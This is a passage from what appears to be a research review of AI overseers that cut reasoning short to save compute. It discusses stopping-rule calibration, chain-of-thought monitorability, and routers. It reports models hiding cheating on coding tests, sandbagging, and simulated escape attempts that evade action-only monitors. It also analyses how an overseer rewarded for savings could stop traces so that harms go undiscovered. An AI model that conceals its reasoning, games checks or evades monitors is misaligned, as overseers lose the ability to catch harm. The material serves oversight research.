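| DEER's confidence score | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Entropy | 4.8% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Uncertainty phrases | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

All four signals worked about equally well on familiar questions, so a test on those alone would not have shown which would fail elsewhere. Classifiers that read the model's hidden states did even worse there. On two 14-billion-parameter models, their false stops rose from 3% and 6% on GSM-MC to 31% and 40% on MiP, although MiP is a small set.

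Many of the guarantees in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* also failed when the task changed. Rules calibrated on one benchmark and used on another lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss back below 5% in every pair.

Conformal Thinking did better when it was moved between mathematics and science, where the error stayed within the limit. But when it was calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, the lower threshold stopped too many runs on solvable problems, because its schedule depends on how long the reasoning usually takes.

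This kind of failure can go unnoticed when the model remains good at its job. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* points out that a model may still solve problems in a new area while the old cutoff lets through too many of its wrong answers. New calibration data can correct the cutoff without changing the model. Random completions can supply that data from the tasks users actually send, provided someone labels the results and applies the weights.

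### When the overseen model adapts to the rule

If developers train the overseen model while the stopping rule is running, the model may learn to write in ways that avoid a stop or bring one sooner. Calibration runs from before that training would then no longer reflect how the model behaves.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study this kind of feedback for methods that predict a set of possible outcomes. They prove that a guarantee weakens by at most the size of the shift in behaviour. If no event becomes more than 10 percentage points more or less likely, a 95% guarantee falls to no lower than 85%.

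The measure of feedback, L, is the largest shift in behaviour per unit of change in the rule. When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible for the settled system, but the calibration data needed grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². An L of 0.5 requires about 4 times as much data as an L of 0, and an L of 0.9 about 100 times as much. When L is 1 or above, no method can guarantee predictions that are both accurate and useful in every such system. A method could guarantee accuracy alone by including every outcome in its prediction, much as a stopping rule could avoid all premature stops by never stopping.

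They did not measure L for reasoning models. In one of their examples, the feedback is stronger when people can easily change the features the rule uses. By that logic, models might adapt easily to Xie and colleagues' phrase counter, although it held up best on new tasks, since a model can simply leave out "impossible to determine". Xie, Wang, Schirmer and their colleagues all used models that had not trained under the stopping rule, so their results don't show whether models would adapt this way.

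One way to manage the feedback is to change the rule slowly. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) first deploy the safest threshold, then collect fresh data and loosen the threshold a little. At each step, the measured error, a margin for sampling luck and a margin for adaptation must together stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, the measured error at the new threshold would be 2%, and the margin for luck is 1 point. That leaves 2 points for adaptation. If the designer assumes that loosening the threshold by a full unit could add 20 points of error, the threshold may move by at most 0.1.

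The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates how strongly the model reacts, and Li and colleagues say that this estimate usually has to come from knowledge of the field. They tested the method on credit decisions. If it were used on an overseer, it would start by letting every run finish. Once the rule began stopping runs, the new data would again be missing the endings of those runs, so each later step would depend on letting some runs, chosen at random, finish.

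The waiting time could then matter more than the cost. If the coding agent does 1,000 tasks a day and the company picks 50 of them at random to finish, it collects 300 calibration runs in six days. If Mahrous and Di Pietro's scaling carried over to stopping rules, this would take 24 days with an L of 0.5 and 600 days with an L of 0.9, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model.

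## Does longer reasoning make a model safer or easier to monitor?

More reasoning could improve safety by changing what the model does, or by giving a monitor more text to check for problems. One can happen without the other. A coding agent might write plainly that it is going to tamper with the tests and then do it, or it might behave well after a trace that nobody can follow. An overseer that sets the token budget affects both the model's behavior and the evidence available for judging it.

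In experiments on these questions, researchers either set the amount of reasoning themselves or trained a model to write less, so the results are evidence about judging or budgeting, but not about one model doing both.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI tested monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. Some evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

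The score, g-mean², multiplies how often the monitor flags cases that have the property by how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Tests that use hints need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint explains only 30 of every 50 such answers, or 60%, so the scoring doesn't require the monitor to find the hint's influence in the rest.

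If the hint has almost no effect, the score is mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one apparent fall in monitorability to this problem. The test was for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Late in training the model had almost stopped doing it, so the monitor seemed to be missing misconduct when there was hardly any to find. The paper's corrected method uses some samples to decide whether an effect is real and the others to calculate the score.

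### Longer traces and the monitorability tax

OpenAI found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning trace did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitoring worked less well in some tests, including one of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

Larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. To measure this, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute (the compute used in the first and largest stage of training) varied by a factor of 100, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could often match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor.

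The smaller model uses more compute to match the larger one. If the operator instead used that extra compute to let the larger model reason for longer, the larger model would usually be slightly more capable than the smaller one. OpenAI calls the capability lost by choosing the more monitorable option a *monitorability tax*. Suppose the large model solves 80% of a company's tasks at low effort. With extra compute, it would solve 84%, while a small model with the same compute would solve 82%. The tax is then two percentage points, and the operator also has to use the extra compute.

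OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests covered maths, science and coding, which are close to what the models had trained on. The comparison also left out waiting time, which could matter a lot to a company whose users expect quick answers.

An overseer that only controls when the model stops can't make this trade, because somebody has already chosen the model. One that can also switch models might easily make the wrong choice, because a large model with a short trace may look efficient on accuracy and tokens but gives the monitor less reasoning to read.

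Compute can also go to the monitor. OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and that reasoning monitors improved when they thought for longer. They improved faster when they could read the overseen model's reasoning trace than when they saw only its actions and answers. Compute saved on the overseen model could therefore let the monitor think for longer, but this would help less if the saving came from removing the trace.

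### Asking questions afterwards

A principal can also get more text to monitor by asking the model a follow-up question after it has answered. OpenAI did this with the original question, trace and answer still in the conversation, asking, for example, whether a hint had affected the model's choice. The monitor then read the new reasoning as well as the old.

Asking a model a follow-up question improved monitorability on average across four reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking, especially when the original reasoning effort was low. Asking repeatedly helped further. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. Monitorability improved less when the monitor saw only the reply, which suggests that the models' replies revealed less than their reasoning.

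Follow-up questions suit a limited compute budget because the operator can reserve them for suspicious cases. But OpenAI tried only a few wordings and describes the results as preliminary. The models had also finished their original work before the questions came, so the test doesn't show how much a model would reveal about reasoning that an overseer had interrupted.

### What compression removes

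Lower reasoning effort and early stopping both shorten a model's reasoning trace. At low effort, the model still completes the trace and may mention the important point, whereas early stopping loses everything after the cut. OpenAI's comparison between effort levels therefore applies more closely to an overseer that sets effort in advance than to one that interrupts the model.

Two studies from October 2026 tested the first kind of loss by training models to write shorter traces. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of pressure: a fixed token limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They then checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a user's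 views or a misleading sentence in a medical question had changed the answer.

Compression mostly preserved monitorability. The models acknowledged these influences about as often as before, although very heavy compression could still make them less monitorable. A model may need only one sentence to admit that a user's opinion affected its answer, but thousands of tokens to explain a difficult diagnosis. Where monitorability fell, the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the trace was than the same model's original traces. Absolute length was a poor guide, and some models wrote longer traces than others but were much less monitorable. The same token limit could therefore reduce monitorability slightly in one model and greatly in another.

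They also measured faithfulness, meaning how well the trace reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Their test measures how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If an observer is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace has added 12 of the 40 missing points, so it scores 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one case, where traces were about 70% shorter, it fell from 38.4% to around 21%. In another, where traces were 65% shorter, it rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

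The declines came mainly from models answering less consistently. One compressed model still named a patient's glucose level as the main risk factor for diabetes, but its answers no longer reliably followed that level. The trace looked like a reasonable explanation but no longer predicted well what the model would do with the next patient.

Monitoring doesn't require perfect faithfulness, as Guan and colleagues explain. A model that multiplies two long numbers can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4 without hindering a monitor that can fill in that step itself. Monitoring becomes harder when the model omits a step the monitor couldn't have filled in.

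### Training a model to leave better evidence

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that compressing a model's reasoning made it measurably less monitorable, and then recovered much of the lost monitorability. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning traces. Another model graded each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer) and from 0 to 4 for legibility. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two grades, so a trace graded 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility scored about 3.46.

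After 200 steps of compression, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, from 3.869 to 3.628 on AIME, and from 3.958 to 3.872 on a broader set of questions. These drops are small on a four-point scale, but the average trace on GPQA-Diamond shrank from about 71 sentences to 24, and a grader of general quality may not detect the loss of one sentence that matters for safety.

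To restore the lost information, Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces that made the model's own output easier to predict. For each question, the model writes several traces with an output after each. The reward for an output o that followed trace z is

log [ P(o given z) / average P(o) over all the sampled traces ],

divided by the length of the output. If an answer has an 80% chance after its own trace and an average chance of 40% over all the traces, the ratio is 2 and the reward is positive. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, because the trace has added nothing that the question didn't already tell the reader.

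A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which innocuous words stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. It also focuses on the least informative traces, and its training uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool.

After this training, the compressed model recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Rewarding longer traces did about as well in this experiment, as one would expect given that the original traces were too short.

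In the other experiments, longer reasoning was a poor substitute for more informative reasoning. One involved a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. A monitor that read its short reasoning traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. Rewarding length made the traces more than four times as long, about 233 tokens on average, but the monitor caught 3.9%. Rewarding informative traces produced almost the same length, 237 tokens, and the monitor caught 37.4%.

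The same pattern appeared when monitors had to predict from unfinished traces whether another 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely to harmful requests. The table gives the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing scores 50%. Average trace lengths are in brackets.

| Set of requests | Original model | Rewarded for informative traces | Rewarded for length |
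|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% (482 tokens) | 74.6% (429) | 58.6% (499) |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% (487 tokens) | 73.4% (461) | 64.7% (500) |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% (484 tokens) | 69.8% (476) | 61.4% (500) |

The informative traces were shorter and easier to judge. A 500-token limit left little room for the length reward to have an effect, so the last column is weak evidence that longer traces are worse. It does show that rewarding length can lead a model to fill the available space without helping the monitor. The results are also encouraging for stopping early, since the monitors worked from unfinished traces and the gains appeared at almost every point tested.

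### Newer models can do more without writing it down

If a model can solve a task without writing out its reasoning, a longer budget lets it write that reasoning out but doesn't require it to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) studied this ability and controllability, which is how well a model can control what its reasoning trace contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, and reinforcement learning could increase controllability. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

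The UK's AI Security Institute has found similar trends. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

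In the institute's tests, newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. This is a separate reason to prefer long traces, because a model that is hiding something has to keep it out of the whole trace. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

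Monitors that see only a model's actions, and not its reasoning trace, can also miss escape attempts. In the least protected of the institute's simulated environments, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting such a monitor, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

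### When more reasoning improves conduct

The argument that reasoning itself makes a model safer began with OpenAI's early reasoning models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested several kinds of attack on o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. In many of the tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The models had no special training against these attacks, so the improvement came from reasoning alone.

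Longer reasoning brought the clearest gains on tasks with an unambiguous right response, such as solving a sum despite planted instructions to give a different answer, or ignoring commands hidden in a web page. On requests for harmful information, where the rules were open to interpretation, some attacks worked just as well however long the model reasoned. In a few tests, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, because the model needed some compute to do what the attacker wanted.

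Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must separate instructions from data, someone must have written adequate rules, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. They present evidence that more reasoning helps with the last requirement. Longer reasoning doesn't make up for vague or missing rules.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning from outside, cutting each trace off at a limit of between 100 and 16,000 tokens and prompting the model to continue if it finished early. This makes the study one of the closer tests of how an external budget affects a model's behavior.

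| Test | Model | Safe responses at 100 tokens | Safe responses at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeping a secret in its prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

Cutting reasoning very short clearly made the first two kinds of conduct worse. Wu and colleagues say longer reasoning helped because it gave the model more opportunity to recognise and follow explicit instructions in the prompt. Longer reasoning did not improve how the model handled harmful requests, which is consistent with the earlier results on ambiguous rules.

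The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the trace instead of the final answer. On the test with planted instructions, the share of safe traces from one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. The basic reason is that each token is another chance to write something unsafe. If the chance is at least p at every token, the chance of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 0.01%, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

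How much this matters depends on who can read the trace and what the model can do while it reasons. A secret that appears in a public trace has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. A planted instruction that the model discusses and then rejects may do no harm. But if the model can use tools while it reasons, it can take a harmful action before it answers.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a later paper, narrows the original finding in another way. It reports that the benefit of extra reasoning fades when attackers have access to a model's gradients (the signals developers use to train it) or can use images as well as text, although extra compute can still help in some of these cases.

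### Refusals often settle early

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that models do much less thinking in their reasoning trace about whether a request is harmful than the text of the trace suggests. They tested four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that models might wrongly refuse.

A simple classifier that read the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy between 76% and 88% depending on the model. The token itself was almost useless for this prediction, so a monitor that read only the text could not have made it.

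Ri and colleagues also cut traces at different points and sampled eight responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split gives 1 and complete agreement gives 0. After only 20% of the trace, average disagreement was below 0.2, roughly equivalent to a 95 to 5 split. Making the models think past their natural stopping point did not change this result.

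Between 15% and 34% of traces swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the response. About three-quarters came when the outcome was already practically fixed. An overseer that grants more tokens when it reads "wait, this could be dangerous" may be using compute on text that doesn't change the response.

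Turning reasoning on changed the usual response to as many as 30% of requests in some tests, but it didn't make any of the four models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three complied more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) attribute a larger role to the reasoning trace. They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 requests, then five responses after each trace. Responses to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace, so the decision whether to refuse was not always complete before the reasoning began.

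Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), the first few sentences of the trace usually determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results on the same model. Ri and colleagues averaged over all kinds of requests, many of them presumably easy to classify, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked cases where the trace made a difference. A few hundred more tokens probably have the best chance of changing a refusal when the request is borderline.

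In both studies, a user asks for something harmful and the model either refuses or complies. A coding agent may instead come across an opportunity to cheat halfway through its work that didn't exist at the first token. Early refusals are therefore no reason to assume that such an agent also decides early whether to cheat.

### What a budgeter can buy

Cutting a model's reasoning can remove evidence, but extending it doesn't reliably make the model safer. An overseer with safety duties should therefore weigh the lost evidence, as well as any lost accuracy, before it cuts a trace. It should extend a trace for safety only if there is reason to think that longer reasoning helps with this kind of task, such as when the model has yet to apply a clear rule.

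The company with the coding agent could also use some of the compute it saves to ask follow-up questions. Suppose its overseer stops all 1,000 tasks halfway, saving 5,000 units, and then asks each agent one question that takes 500 tokens of reasoning to answer. This uses 500 units, the same as finishing 100 randomly chosen tasks. If the monitor recognises every plan it reads, finishing those 100 tasks would reveal about two of the 20 expected harmful plans. Questioning all 1,000 agents would reveal more if it brought out more than one in ten of the harmful plans.

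It's hard to guess whether they would. A follow-up question can bring out something the model has already considered but not written down, but not a plan it would have formed only in the half of the trace it never wrote. To find those plans, the company would still have to let some runs finish.

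## What happens when the overseer is rewarded for saving compute?

If an overseer's training rewards it for saving compute, it will tend to cut runs short even when the principal would rather see the rest. How strong that tendency is depends on what else the reward counts. Suppose the company with the coding agent trains its overseer to maximise

task value − compute cost − P × number of harms penalised,

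where P is the penalty for one harm, in the same units as compute. Stopping a task halfway saves 5 units. Assume that the stop doesn't affect the value of the work, and that the agent still carries out any harmful plan, which now goes ahead unseen. With a 2% risk per task, stopping adds an expected penalty of 0.02 × P. It therefore pays whenever P is below 250.

The risk depends on when the agent forms its plan. If it would have done so only while writing the second half, stopping it before then would prevent the harm and save compute without risk.

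The overseer also has to expect that somebody will find the harm. If the company discovers and penalises only one harm in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.002 × P, and stopping pays whenever P is below 2,500. In general,

break-even penalty = saving / (risk of harm × chance of discovery).

Suppose each harm costs the company 1,000 units and the company sets P at 1,000. If the overseer stops all 1,000 tasks, the company saves 5,000 units but suffers 20 expected harms, which cost it 20,000. The overseer loses only 2,000 in penalties, for the two harms that are discovered, so its score rises by 3,000 while the company loses 15,000 overall.

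### Stopping makes harm harder to find

The company could correct for this by multiplying the penalty by ten if the chance of discovery stayed the same, but the overseer changes that chance by stopping.

Suppose the company finds harms only through random completion, finishing 50 of the stopped tasks each day, and the overseer keeps its credit for the saving. Those 50 tasks contain one harmful plan on average, whether the overseer stopped 50 tasks or 1,000. With a penalty of 1,000 units for each harmful plan found, the overseer's expected loss is 1,000 units in both cases, but its savings grow from 250 units to 5,000. Its savings exceed its expected loss once it stops more than 200 tasks. Finishing a fixed share of the stopped tasks would remove the advantage of stopping more, but at the same penalty the share would have to be at least a quarter.

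Discovery can also depend on what the trace contains. Suppose the overseer misses one in five of the plans it reads. When it misses one in a finished trace, the plan is still on record, and investigators later find the source of 80% of the resulting harms. When it stops a task halfway, investigators have only the damage as evidence and find the source of 10%.

| | Task finished | Task stopped halfway |
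|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.4% | 2% |
| Chance that investigators trace a harm | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a penalty | 0.32% | 0.2% |

Stopping early causes five times as much harm but leads to fewer penalties. Raising the penalty P then makes the problem worse, because it gives the overseer another reason to stop. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which here is stopping early, so this can happen even if the overseer doesn't understand what it is hiding.

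These invented figures show the direction of the incentive, but not how far a trained overseer would follow it. The objective also doesn't reward evidence for its own sake, so it would never justify accepting a monitorability tax.

### The multitask problem

Economists studied this problem long before AI overseers existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed workers who divide their attention between several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

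With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and leaving out an adjustment for measurement error, the best reward per unit of measured work is

value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced).

Suppose a unit of effort on saving compute is worth 5 to the principal but displaces half a unit of safety work, which is worth 8 per unit. The best reward for that effort is then 5 − 4 = 1. If it displaces three-quarters of a unit, the best reward is 5 − 6 = −1, so the principal should penalise the saving.

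Paying a fixed wage sometimes works better than offering a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who wants a contractor to finish on time and attend to detail, but can easily measure only the first. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail and that time spent on one goal is taken from the other. Any bonus for speed then leads the contractor to focus entirely on speed. On a fixed wage, the contractor will still work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two goals, so the homeowner can ask for both.

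A token budget with no reward for using less of it would be the overseer's equivalent of a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as substitutes for incentives, and they find that employers use constraints most where performance is hard to assess. A rule that the overseer may not stop certain kinds of task would be such a constraint.

An overseer that also controls compute has a worse version of the teachers' problem. Drilling takes time away from other teaching, but a teacher with enough hours could do both. The overseer is rewarded for the compute it saves by stopping a trace, but stopping the trace also removes the evidence, so giving the overseer more time or ability wouldn't resolve the conflict.

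Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI models. They describe a model's behaviour as a mixture of what its evaluation rewards and what the principal actually wants, with a share λ for the first. (This λ has nothing to do with the token penalty used earlier.) For each quality of the work, a distortion index compares the weight the model gives it with the weight the principal would give it:

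- for a quality that the evaluation measures, λ × (reward weight / principal's weight) + (1 − λ);
- for a quality that it doesn't measure, 1 − λ.

If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation weights compute savings twice as heavily as the principal would, savings have an index of 1.5 and unmeasured safety has an index of 0.5. Relative to safety, savings then count for three times as much as the principal intends.

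Wang and Huang prove that a model of this kind always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities when effort is limited. This result depends on their assumptions, including that λ is above zero, although they call it inevitable. If training made a model fully share the principal's aims, the distortion would disappear. Principals can estimate λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation.

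They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. If developers only double their evaluation effort when the number of tools doubles, they cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

### What happens when developers do reward savings

Developers put a price on compute not only in stopping rules but also in routers and orchestrators, which are models that hand tasks to other models. In *xRouter* (2025), the reward is

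success × (K − λC),

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the models used, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose K is 1, and the cost term comes to 0.1 for a cheap model and 0.5 for an expensive one. If the cheap model succeeds 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.54. If the expensive one succeeds 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.45, so the router learns to pick the cheap model although it fails four times as often.

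The router gets no reward when a task fails, so it gains nothing by saving compute on a failed task. But it can be rewarded for saving compute on a task that succeeds and does harm. If a coding agent passed its tests by tampering with them and nobody noticed, the task would earn the full reward.

*Router-R1* (2025) likewise rewards correct answers and low cost, where cost grows with the size of the chosen model and the length of its output. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) adds rewards for speed and for following the user's preferences, which can include ignoring cost. None of these rewards has a separate term for harm.

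A reward for saving compute doesn't always make a model choose the option that uses the least. In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestrator learned to divide work between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of maths problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. On ALFWorld, where models carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, its share fell from 55% to 32%.

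The orchestrator used more compute where it brought more successes, as the multitask theory would predict when developers can measure success. This is evidence about learned budgeting, but the published results concern task performance and cost, so they don't show what happens to a safety duty that isn't measured.

### A price on harm or a limit on risk

The penalty P lets the overseer trade harm against saved compute. A principal could instead set a limit on harm, telling the overseer to save as much compute as it can while letting through no more than, say, five harmful plans per 1,000 tasks.

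Suppose the 20 expected plans are spread unevenly, with a 9% risk in each of the 200 tasks that handle passwords and a 0.25% risk in each of the other 800. Suppose also that the overseer knows these risks and that the company discovers every harm.

| Rule | Tasks stopped | Units saved | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 per harm | 800 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Price of 50 per harm | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
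| Limit of 5 harms | 833 | 4,165 | 5 |

The price works well if the company sets it correctly. If the company sets it at 50 when a harm really costs 1,000, the overseer stops everything. The limit protects against that mistake, but it also lets the overseer use up the whole allowance. To save the last 165 units, the overseer stops 33 password tasks and lets through about three more harms, which cost the company 3,000.

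To set a penalty for harms, somebody has to measure how bad a harm is, in the same units as compute, and how often harms are discovered. Enforcing a limit on harms instead requires knowing how many stopped tasks would have contained one, which somebody can estimate by completing a random sample of them. The principal must still decide how many harms are acceptable, but doesn't need to assign a value to each one. The company could also combine the two by raising the penalty until measured harm fell below the limit, much as Zhai and colleagues turn a limit on total compute into a penalty per sample. Undiscovered harms would then leave the penalty too low.

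Neither rule works if the overseer supplies the risk estimates and nobody checks them. If the overseer puts the risk of password tasks at 0.25% as well, it predicts only 2.5 harms from stopping everything. That satisfies the limit of five and makes stopping worthwhile at a penalty of 1,000, but the true number of harms is still 20.

The measure of harm also needs a fixed scale. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training models to give safe answers, criticises harm scores learned from pairs of answers. When both answers are harmless, the scorer must still rate one as worse, and it may learn to penalise words such as "lock picking" regardless of context. A limit on harm requires knowing how many answers are harmful, which these scores don't show because they only rank answers against each other.

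### The ChatGPT router

The best-known case of a system that allocated compute and also had a safety role is the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. OpenAI didn't list cost or safety among these signals, but it didn't present the list as complete.

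Many users disliked the router. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI quickly brought back an older model for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. The technology site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models.

Overall, though, the router increased the use of expensive models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning model use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

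In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, it was testing the change. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025).

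This arrangement lasted a few weeks. On October 3, OpenAI updated the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending distressed users to it instead if they were using the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model and replied sooner. By OpenAI's measure, the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

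On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* presented this as a way "to maximize choice".

WIRED reported other motives for the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarises the story, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder also points to the cost of sending more requests to expensive models, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a cost-saving measure. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It kept the router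 for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might restore the router for free users once the technology improved.

Both outlets also described the change as the loss of a safety feature. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. OpenAI's published results partly support this. The table gives the share of responses that broke none of its rules in conversations chosen to be difficult. The earlier tests scored two kinds of self-harm conversation separately, so those rows have two figures.

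| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% | 95.9%, 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 25.1% | 68.8% | 89.3%, 85.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4% | 98.6% | 89.3%, 94.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The GPT-5 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and the GPT-5.2 figures from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis and mania), the fast model overtook the reasoning model in October and stayed ahead. On self-harm, it scored lower both times. The fast GPT-5.2 model also did worse than the reasoning model on requests for illicit help (82.7% compared with 95.3%) and against jailbreaks (87.8% compared with 97.5%).

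The December change therefore probably made little difference to free users with signs of psychosis, because their conversations already went to the fast model. It may have mattered more for other risky conversations that the router would have sent to the reasoning model because they were complex. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of harm before and after the change, and one would be hard to make. The GPT-5.1 addendum notes that bad responses in sensitive situations are so rare that small live tests give very uncertain results.

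OpenAI kept adjusting how long its models think. In January 2026, it lowered two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, meant for more thorough reasoning, and OpenAI didn't restore it until February 4. In March, free and Go users still had to select reasoning from a menu. By October, they had GPT-6 Luna, while subscribers to the more expensive plans had the larger GPT-6 Sol.

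### Fable 5 sends risky requests to a weaker model

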